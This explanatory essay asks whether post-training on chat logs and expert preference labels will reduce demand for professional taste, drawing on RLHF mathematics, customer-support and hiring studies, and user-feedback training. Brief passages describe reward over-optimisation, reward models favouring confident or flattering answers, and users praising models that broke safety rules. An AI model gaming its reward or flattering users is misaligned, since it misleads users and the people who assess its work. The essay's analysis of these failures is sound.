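# Will training AI on chat logs and expert feedback erode the need for professional taste?

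## The claim and how human judgement enters a model

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A second stage, called post-training, turns the model into something people can use and relies heavily on human judgement. Some of that judgement comes from chat logs, which are stored conversations between people and models or between workers and customers. Developers also pay professionals to write example answers or to say which of two answers is better.

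Some people predict that models trained on enough of these records will learn professionals' sense of what is good as well as the skill of producing it, and that employers will then need fewer people to supply that sense. This sense is professional taste, the trained ability to judge which of several acceptable pieces of work, or courses of action, is better, often without being able to state the rule. For example, two versions of a contract clause may both be enforceable, but a senior lawyer will still prefer one at a glance.

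Taste of this kind rests on tacit knowledge, which people use reliably but cannot fully put into words. If professionals could write down their standards completely, developers could simply put them in the model's instructions. Collecting judgements avoids this problem because people can give a verdict without explaining it. Nathan Lambert adds in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

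### Is taste a lasting advantage?

Many people in the technology industry believe that taste will be what is left for humans. *Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026) collects their statements. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that once anyone can make anything, the difference will lie in what people choose to make. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill". Such talk became common enough that the New Yorker writer Kyle Chayka wrote about the trend itself in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*. In late November, Moussa (2026) was still asking in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* whether taste is the "final moat" against replacement.

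Philip Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, thinks they are repeating a mistake. Two years earlier, journalists had declared that prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions to a model, would be a lasting profession. The journalists were right that programmers would write more and more prompts, but did not foresee that models would improve until skilful wording hardly mattered. Su expects taste, which in software has come to mean deciding what to build, to lose its importance in the same way.

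Su objects that people use "taste" inconsistently. Some mean whatever current models cannot yet do, and others mean an ineffable human quality that no machine could have by definition. Even when the word has a firm meaning, such as a knack for products that the public will love, he thinks almost nobody has it, including the product managers who are surest that they do. He grants that a Steve Jobs would become more valuable than ever, but doubts that other people would.

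The complaint about definitions is fair. The analogy is weaker, because Su faults others for extending a single trend to infinity and then does the same himself. Even the fate of prompting is disputed. *Prompt engineering is far from dead* quotes one of the creators of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who expects prompting to remain as useful a skill as writing or public speaking. Prompting became less important because models got better at working out what people wanted. For taste to become less important in the same way, models would first have to learn it from somebody.

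*Taste Is Not a Moat* (Shankar, 2026) describes how AI training might erode the need for professional taste. Shankar borrows the term "alpha" from finance, where it means an investor's return above the market's, which shrinks as others copy the strategy. In Shankar's view, a professional's judgement is valuable only to the extent that it improves on a model's default output, and that output keeps improving, partly because professionals' jobs are changing. Shankar's marketer no longer writes campaigns but reads twenty generated drafts, flags the three that feel subtly wrong, works out why, and turns the reason into a standing instruction. Such instructions and corrections eventually reach the training data of later models. Shankar thinks this happens even if no developer trains on the marketer's own files, because people click on, share and imitate work that shows good judgement, and the next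 model learns from the imitations.

That shift is plausible, but Shankar does not measure how much of the marketer's judgement carries over. The essay also leaves the question of jobs more open than its title suggests. Shankar reports that marketing teams are shrinking, but one person's blind spots become the whole system's, which is a reason to employ more people as judges.

In *But where does taste come from?*, the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) agrees that models will consume anything good enough to be worth consuming, but she disagrees with people who hope to earn a living from their taste while a model does the work. She argues that people develop taste in a craft by practising it, as they try things, fail, and discover that they dislike what they expected to like. The favourite counterexample is the record producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and is paid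 for confidence in his taste. Lemmer-Webber replies that Rubin directed musicians with exceptional taste of their own, whereas someone directing a language model is directing "the averages". She also suspects that the tools dull their users' taste, though her evidence is one blogger who read model output every day for a year and then found its cadence in their own posts.

Her argument is about the supply of taste, while Shankar's is about the need for it. Supply and need can fall together. If practitioners stop practising faster than models improve, those who still have taste could become more sought after, at least for a while, even as there is less work for them overall.

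Nguyen objects to the idea that taste is a quantity some people have more of than others. As a teenager she scrolled through thousands of posters, magazines and websites and learned to recognise and name their styles, and she later refined her work through classes and colleagues' feedback. She concedes that this looks much like how developers train a model, but argues that people are more selective, learning from far less material and from material that seems irrelevant. She kept looking at Belgian avant-garde fashion from the 1990s while her job was designing software, and the mathematician June Huh, a Fields medallist, first dropped out of school to write poetry.

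She then draws on Immanuel Kant and Hannah Arendt to describe taste as something people do with one another. Someone who calls a thing beautiful is seeking agreement that no proof can compel, and so takes on the job of explaining why. Taste also shifts, and when one style wins everywhere, a backlash usually follows. On this view, last year's preference data records where an argument about taste stood at the time.

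Neither point rules out training. A developer can also be selective about data and can collect fresh judgements every month. But Nguyen is right that the industry's position is odd, because many of the people who expect models to write novels and prove theorems also expect taste to stay human. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that language models already contain judgements of taste, from literary criticism to numerical ratings of their answers. She also gives a historical precedent that weighs against Su's view. In 1835, when British factories made more goods than any other country's but French products dominated the luxury market, the statesman William Ewart persuaded Parliament to investigate how to improve the nation's taste. The inquiry led to public design schools and to museums such as the V&A. Automating production had made trained taste seem scarcer, although the factory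 machines, unlike AI models, did not learn from the designers.

### Four needs for taste

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "taste" for several different jobs. The most obvious is correcting drafts. Machajewski (2026) places the human contribution here in *Taste Is Not Talent*, written for teachers, and argues that when a machine can draft the essay, the remaining skill is judging the draft's worth. Choosing among versions is easier, since the person only has to pick one and need not know how to fix the others.

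Graham uses "taste" to mean the ability to decide what to make, before any draft exists. Su thinks most product managers lack this ability. *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that coding agents have made deciding what to build the slow step in software, and places a high value on product managers who can decide quickly, by gut, and be right much of the time.

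Experts can also supply the judgements that models learn from. A discussion in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that AI companies will hire scientists to "distill research taste from", and that the supply of data would limit how fast this happens.

These needs do not have to rise and fall together. Better first-attempt quality, meaning the quality of a model's output before anyone corrects it or chooses among several versions, reduces the need for correction and makes choosing less important. It does little by itself to settle what is worth making. Demand for training judgements may even grow while demand for correction shrinks, because developers buy those judgements to reduce the need for correction. An editor who fixes a draft improves only that draft, but if the editor's verdict goes into training, and training works, it alters every later draft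 the model writes for anybody. A boom in hiring experts to teach models is therefore not evidence against the prediction that the need for professional taste will erode.

### From a judgement to a trained model

The simplest method is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce examples of human work or decisions. For language models, practitioners usually call it supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of requests and good responses, such as a customer's question and a skilled agent's reply. Given the request, the model assigns a probability to each token of the response in turn. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens the human wrote more probable. After many examples, the model tends to write similar responses to requests that were not in the examples.

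Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that the model usually reads the user's messages as context but isn't trained to reproduce them, so it learns how to respond and not how to ask. This has some bearing on taste because, in a chat log, the user makes many of the decisions about what to produce, and the model usually isn't trained to reproduce those decisions.

Lambert also notes that strong models now write most of the examples for this stage, but that developers still need people for unfamiliar kinds of task, such as knowledge work in healthcare and law. Imitation is also limited because copying a decision does not reveal whether it turned out well.

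When several responses would be acceptable, developers use preference labels, which record which of two outputs a judge preferred. The model produces two answers to the same request, a person picks one, and the developer stores the request with the chosen and rejected answers. The person may be a paid specialist or an ordinary user whose chatbot has shown them two replies side by side. Developers can also use implicit feedback, which comes from users' actions, such as keeping an edit or asking again, rather than their ratings.

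A label of this kind carries little information. Lambert explains in his textbook that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be poor. The label does not describe the answer an expert would have wanted, and it tends to lose how strongly the judge preferred one answer. Many labelling forms let a judge mark an answer as slightly or much better, but developers commonly reduce this to chosen and rejected before training. Meta kept some of that information when it trained Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was strong, but dropped this method in Llama 3 because the gains had diminished.

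The next step is to train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and whose scores then guide the training of another model. It needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A 1-point lead gives answer A a 73% chance, and a 2-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training starts from arbitrary scores and penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the judge's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored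 it 1 point below. Adjusting the model to reduce this penalty over many thousands of pairs produces a scorer that can also rate answers no judge has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, on differences in reward.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the scores only estimate what people want, the developer adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A number called β sets the penalty's strength. If β is too low, training can cause over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

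Preference optimisation takes a shorter path and trains the model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives it from the same ingredients. For any set of scores and any β, one can write down the ideal model that reinforcement learning is trying to reach. Running that equation backwards gives the score of an answer in terms of the model itself:

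score = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model) + a constant

The constant is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a penalty that training can lower directly, because it depends only on how probable the model makes the chosen and rejected answers. The weakness is that the model can satisfy the labels without becoming more likely to give the answer the judge chose. Only the gap between the two answers matters, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further.

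### How a majority outvotes its experts

All of this assumes that the judges share one scale of quality and read it with some noise. Suppose instead that lay users and experts prefer different answers. A developer has 100 labels comparing answers A and B. Ninety come from lay users, who choose A 60% of the time, and ten from experts, who choose B 90% of the time. A gets 54 votes from the lay users and 1 from the experts, so it leads B by 55 to 45. With the best-fitting scores, the formula gives 0.55, so rA - rB = ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The reward model favours A because the lay users supplied most of the labels.

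Fitting the two groups separately shows how much information the combined fit loses. The lay users' labels alone would put A ahead by 0.41, a mild preference, while the experts' labels alone would put B ahead by 2.20. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would leave A's lead at 0.20 and only make it look more certain. B ties with A only if experts supply a fifth of the labels or the developer counts each expert's label 2.25 times.

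Optimisation can then enlarge the small lead. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((rA - rB)/β) in the ideal solution that Lambert derives. With β at 1, the odds become 55 to 45, the same as the vote. With β at 0.1, they become about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives A in 88% of the cases where it gives either answer.

A real reward model generalises from many different pairs, not from a hundred votes about one, but the same arithmetic applies to whatever features the pairs share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most labellers do that and a few specialists do not, confidence earns a higher score. Flattery can be rewarded in the same way. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists what the single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone,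 format, length and taste, along with the labeller's culture and how the screen presented the choice.

Real labels show a gap between experts and lay judges, though a smaller one than in the example. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this figure as a minimum because these pairs are the easier ones. Yet both groups ranked the six competing models in the same order, so someone comparing a few models can hire either group with little risk. The choice could matter more when training a reward model, which uses the labels one pair at a time. Jha expects the disagreement to carry over into reward models but did not test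 that.

A developer who has recorded who gave each label can weight the experts more heavily or fit their labels separately. Without that record, the 55 votes for A could equally have come from 100 similar people with a faint preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states more generally that when different kinds of judges make only pairwise choices, no finite amount of data identifies the separate groups. Telling the groups apart requires asking people to rank three or more answers.

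Buying labels only from experts prevents them from being outvoted by non-experts, and it is the obvious remedy for professional work, but experts also disagree with each other. Across the whole MultiPref dataset, the two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Fatigue and unclear instructions probably explain some of that disagreement, and differences in taste probably explain some of the rest, but a preference label doesn't record the cause.

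## Customer support: an assistant trained on skilled agents' chats

In customer support, a company's records show how each conversation ended, so developers don't have to rely only on judges, who may disagree. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied the effects of giving a company's support staff an assistant trained on such records. They followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large business software firm. The average session took 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time diagnosing the problem.

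The best agents ask more questions before they suggest a fix, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. They also know how to calm an angry customer and when to explain something more simply. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and managers struggled to pass it on. In weekly coaching sessions, they often just told agents to shorten their chats, without explaining how.

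### From old chats to suggested replies

An outside AI company built the assistant by fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on past chats between agents and customers. Each chat was labelled with its outcome, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The model learned to imitate these chats, and the company gave those by top performers more weight, which corrected for experts being outnumbered in the data. A further round of training, similar to RLHF, favoured replies that expressed empathy, offered suitable documentation and avoided unprofessional language.

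During a chat, the assistant suggested replies for the agent to send and showed links to the firm's technical documents. Only the agent saw these suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. If the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

The firm introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Members of the same team got access in different months because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget capped the number of users. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in performance after getting access with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it, adjusting for experience. This comparison would overstate the benefit if managers had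 picked agents who were already improving. To check for this, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date the first member of the team got access, and found an effect at least as large.

### Novices gained and the best agents slipped

With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved, already 82%, hardly changed, and neither did customer satisfaction. (The 2023 working paper gave the overall gain as 14%.)

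The gains varied widely with skill and experience. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour. New agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Agents with more than a year's experience solved no more problems per hour than before, and neither did the most skilled fifth. The quality of the most skilled agents' work also fell slightly, as they solved a smaller share of problems and their customers were less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

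Judging roughly from this decline, the assistant's first attempts seem to have been better than a weak agent's and a little worse than a strong agent's. But GPT-3 is now many generations old, so the study is better evidence of how a model passes on habits than of how well a current model would handle the chats.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar split. In early 2024, the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents an assistant built on its own Qwen models. Weaker agents gained most, while the fifth with the best earlier ratings received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem. These top agents were handling several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each one. Across all agents, customers gave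 slightly higher ratings but just as many came back, so a developer who trained only on the ratings would have counted this as better support.

### Did the assistant spread skilled agents' habits?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs that weaker agents had picked up the habits of stronger ones by comparing the text of their chats. They used a similarity score, where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning and 0 that they are unrelated. Without the assistant, the similarity between weak and strong agents' chats held steady at 0.55. With it, the score rose to 0.61, about halfway to the 0.67 found when comparing a strong agent's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived. Weaker agents' writing also changed more than stronger agents' did.

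This convergence fits the idea that weaker agents were learning from stronger ones. But the researchers found that both groups accepted the assistant's suggestions at similar rates, so some of the convergence may only show that everyone had adopted its phrasing. Customers' questions may also have changed, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

Outages provided a better test, because the system sometimes failed for minutes or hours and agents had to work alone. Agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived, and the gain grew with months of use. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

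The agents had apparently learned something, though it is hard to say how much. They finished chats 15–25% faster during outages, compared with 10–15% when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have helped, so the estimates are probably noisy or the chats during outages were easier. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent had solved the problem.

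### What the firm still needed experts for

The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest. Someone still had to work out the first good answers to a new problem. The firm's products were fairly stable, and old chats would have been less useful if the products had changed faster.

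The best agents might also stop supplying new answers. They came to accept suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their work suffered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the assistant would then have fewer original solutions to learn from. They saw no sign of this during the study, since agents who started later, with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as earlier agents had.

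A firm could need expert work on every new problem and still employ far fewer experts, because an answer in the training data can reach every agent. The researchers roughly estimated that the firm they studied could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. But better support might lead more customers to ask for help, which would increase the need for agents. The researchers had no data on how the firm's hiring changed.

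Brynjolfsson and colleagues also lacked data on individual pay, and they do not report any payment to top agents for the use of their chats in training. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of take-home pay. The managers thought the assistant might have increased bonuses for a time, but said that firms commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. A top agent could therefore have faced a harder target because colleagues were using an assistant trained on that agent's chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to reward people for the training data they produce. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

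### Fewer junior hires

Customer support is one of the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

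The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to help them work. The researchers also scored occupations on how much they rely on tacit knowledge, judging by the work experience and on-the-job training they require. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with higher scores. This is consistent with models replacing written-down knowledge more easily than judgement, but the score also counts mechanical knowledge and coaching, so it is a loose measure of taste.

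These are correlations. The best causal evidence comes from a study of programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 large firms that were already customers of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and reviewing code. In January 2023 GitHub began selling these firms Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Firms found it easier to buy Copilot when their existing GitHub contract came up for review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed. Comparing firms with earlier and later reviews therefore separates Copilot's effect from growing firms' tendency to adopt new tools sooner.

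Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the timing, hiring of technical staff was 29% lower after a year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Firms became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. These hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before and more often held an advanced degree. Departures did not increase. The data end in June 2025, before rival assistants such as Claude Code were on sale to large firms.

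Earlier experiments had found that novices gain the most from AI, as they did in customer support. But Raymond and Dillon found that employers hired fewer novices, perhaps because experienced engineers could now give the simpler work to AI. So far, demand for experienced workers has held up better than demand for beginners.

### Other reasons for the fall in hiring

Hiring in these occupations began to slow before ChatGPT was released. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. A general slowdown hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions.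 Even at firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between 2022 and the end of 2024.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested several explanations for the gap of about 18 percentage points between young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap, controlling for remote work reduced it to 15 points, and controlling for the share of workers with degrees halved it to 9. The last result is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, but AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case controlling for degrees removes part of AI's own effect.

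Figures for workers without degrees suggest that education is not the whole explanation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since extended to the first half of 2026, found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% on average in the quarter of occupations where exposure to AI had grown most. Among those without a bachelor's degree, the number fell by about 15%.

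The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, although the two sources gave similar figures for professional, information and financial services. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a different national survey that runs to September 2026, reports that employment of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen by roughly an eighth relative to trends among older workers and in other jobs, although the number of these young workers had barely changed.

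Unemployment figures give less reason to blame AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, relative to earlier summers or to other groups. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment had risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI.

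These findings could be consistent if the young people who would have taken these jobs are not looking for work, and so do not count as unemployed. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces most of the decline to fewer people moving straight into jobs from outside the workforce. But Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job without looking for one, and still found no significant increase. Some of those who missed out on exposed jobs have probably found other work. The evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring is strong for programmers at large firms and much weaker for support agents. None of these studies separates the effect of training on experts' work from the effect of AI in general.

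### Losing the practice that builds judgement

Even a modest fall in junior hiring could matter later, because many people acquire professional judgement in junior jobs. Ide (2025) models this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considering a technology that does beginners' work and makes experts more productive. Beginners learn by working beside experts, so if they lose access to the best firms and mentors, there will eventually be fewer experts for the technology to assist. The technology would simply be a benefit if the supply of experts were fixed. Each firm has reason to let others do the training, since a trained employee can leave.

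People who keep their jobs may also learn less if they rely on AI, though experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

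The way people used the assistant seems to explain much of the difference. Contractor and Reyes's participants gained most when they asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, later unaided work suffered mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. However, the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for full solutions may already have been less interested in learning.

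The support agents who copied the assistant most closely improved most at working without it, which seems to contradict this pattern. But an agent who sent a suggested reply saw at once how the customer reacted and had to continue the conversation, whereas someone who copies a finished solution may never find out why it worked. Handling routine chats quickly is also a skill that is easier to learn by copying than the skill of diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

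The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors got worse after using AI. In it, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 already experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Deciding whether a patch of tissue looks suspicious is a trained judgement, so the study tests something closer to taste than a quiz does. But it was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

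Beginners may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with such software later did better when working independently than doctors who trained without it, though the study compared only six people.

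## Chatbots: learning from users' replies and ratings

Customer-support logs were useful for training because skilled agents wrote the answers. A chatbot's logs contain the model's own answers, so human judgement appears mainly in how users react to them.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted these reactions into types. Dissatisfied users may rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong, explain how to correct it, or ask for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis, while satisfied users may thank or praise the chatbot. The researchers labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. Complaints and corrections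 were common, especially later in a conversation, while praise was rare.

Users can also rate an answer directly, for example with a thumbs-up. A rating is easier to train on than a sentence that someone has to interpret, but few people give one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about one message in a thousand.

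### Which chats developers train on

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out.

In late 2026, companies still differ in when they train on users' chats. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats with Claude if they allow it, and keeps those chats for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Google trains on chats with Gemini while a setting called Keep Activity is on. When the setting is off, Google trains only on what users send as feedback, according to the privacy notice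 quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Meta can also use conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertisements, as Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports.

OpenAI does not train on business customers' chats unless they opt in, and Anthropic's consumer terms do not cover its business plans. These policies probably keep many of the most useful corrections out of training. An accountant who corrects a chatbot at work knows the subject, but the correction usually isn't used for training if the firm has a business account. Professionals who use personal accounts almost certainly supply some corrections, though none of these companies publishes how many.

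### Turning a reply into a training signal

A developer with access to the chats still has to work out how to train on them, because a reply such as "that's too long" is neither an example of a good answer nor a choice between two answers. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues found a way to learn from such replies without ratings or a reward model (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026).

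They divide each conversation into overlapping pieces, each containing the history so far, the model's response and the user's next message. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO.

The training program first computes how probable the model found each token of its response, given the history alone. It then gives the same model the history with the complaint added, described as a future message that should guide the answer. The model does not write a new answer. The program only computes how probable each token of the old response has become. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model in this better-informed state the hindsight policy. The training signal for each token is

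signal = log(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

Suppose the comma after YES has a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.06 with it. The signal is log(0.06/0.6), or about -2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue past YES in similar conversations. If the probability of YES itself rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its signal is about +0.18, and training makes YES slightly more likely. Over many conversations, the model learns to respond more as it would have if it had known the complaints in advance. This is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher.

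Many messages contain no feedback, and the method mostly ignores them. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities of the email's tokens hardly changed. When a user instead asked for a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Just" became much less probable.

The method can only teach what a user puts into words and the model can already act on. This is a serious limit for taste, which often means sensing that something is wrong without being able to say why. If a user senses this and closes the window, there is no next message to learn from.

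### What the training achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which gave them about 50,000 pieces. Most of their experiments used WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with complaints, corrections or requests for revision. They also tried 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table gives the results, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters.

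| Test | Before training | After selected chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
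| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, mostly gained less than a point.

These gains are modest, but they seem to come from the users' replies. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older GPT models had written those answers, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements from a different method, so learning from users' conversations does not depend on one technique.

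The method can also learn one person's preferences. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the preferences, the model soon adapted. But a second model both simulated the user and judged the summaries, and "short and casual" is much easier to state than most professional standards. No professionals graded the output in any of these experiments. The results show that models got better at giving users what they asked for, which is only part of good work.

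### How noisy is the feedback?

Liu and colleagues had less success with similar data. They first tried the simplest approach, which encourages answers that users praised and discourages those they complained about. When they trained Vicuna, a small model, this way on LMSYS conversations, its score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

Part of the trouble is that users sometimes praise a model for breaking its safety rules. The LMSYS chats came from a site where people go to test models, and many of the requests that ended in praise were attempts to get a model to break those rules.

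Liu and colleagues then used the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each answer that had drawn a complaint, with the complaint in view, and trained Vicuna on the rewrites. With WildChat data, this raised Vicuna's score on a test of short questions to 6.86 out of 10, compared with 6.38 when it was trained on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to the original requests. On WildBench, though, Vicuna scored 23.4 after training on the rewrites, lower than both the 28.0 it scored with the fresh answers and the 26.0 it scored before any training. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

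Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers measure success. They took good answers, planted an error in each, and asked models to improve them with or without a user's comment on the problem. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 43% to 78% for a small model and from 86% to 96% for a large one. An AI judge then compared the two versions in cases where only the one written with the comment had fixed the error. For the large model's answers, the judge preferred the corrected version only 55% of the time. An experiment that relies on such a judge could therefore miss much of the benefit of feedback.

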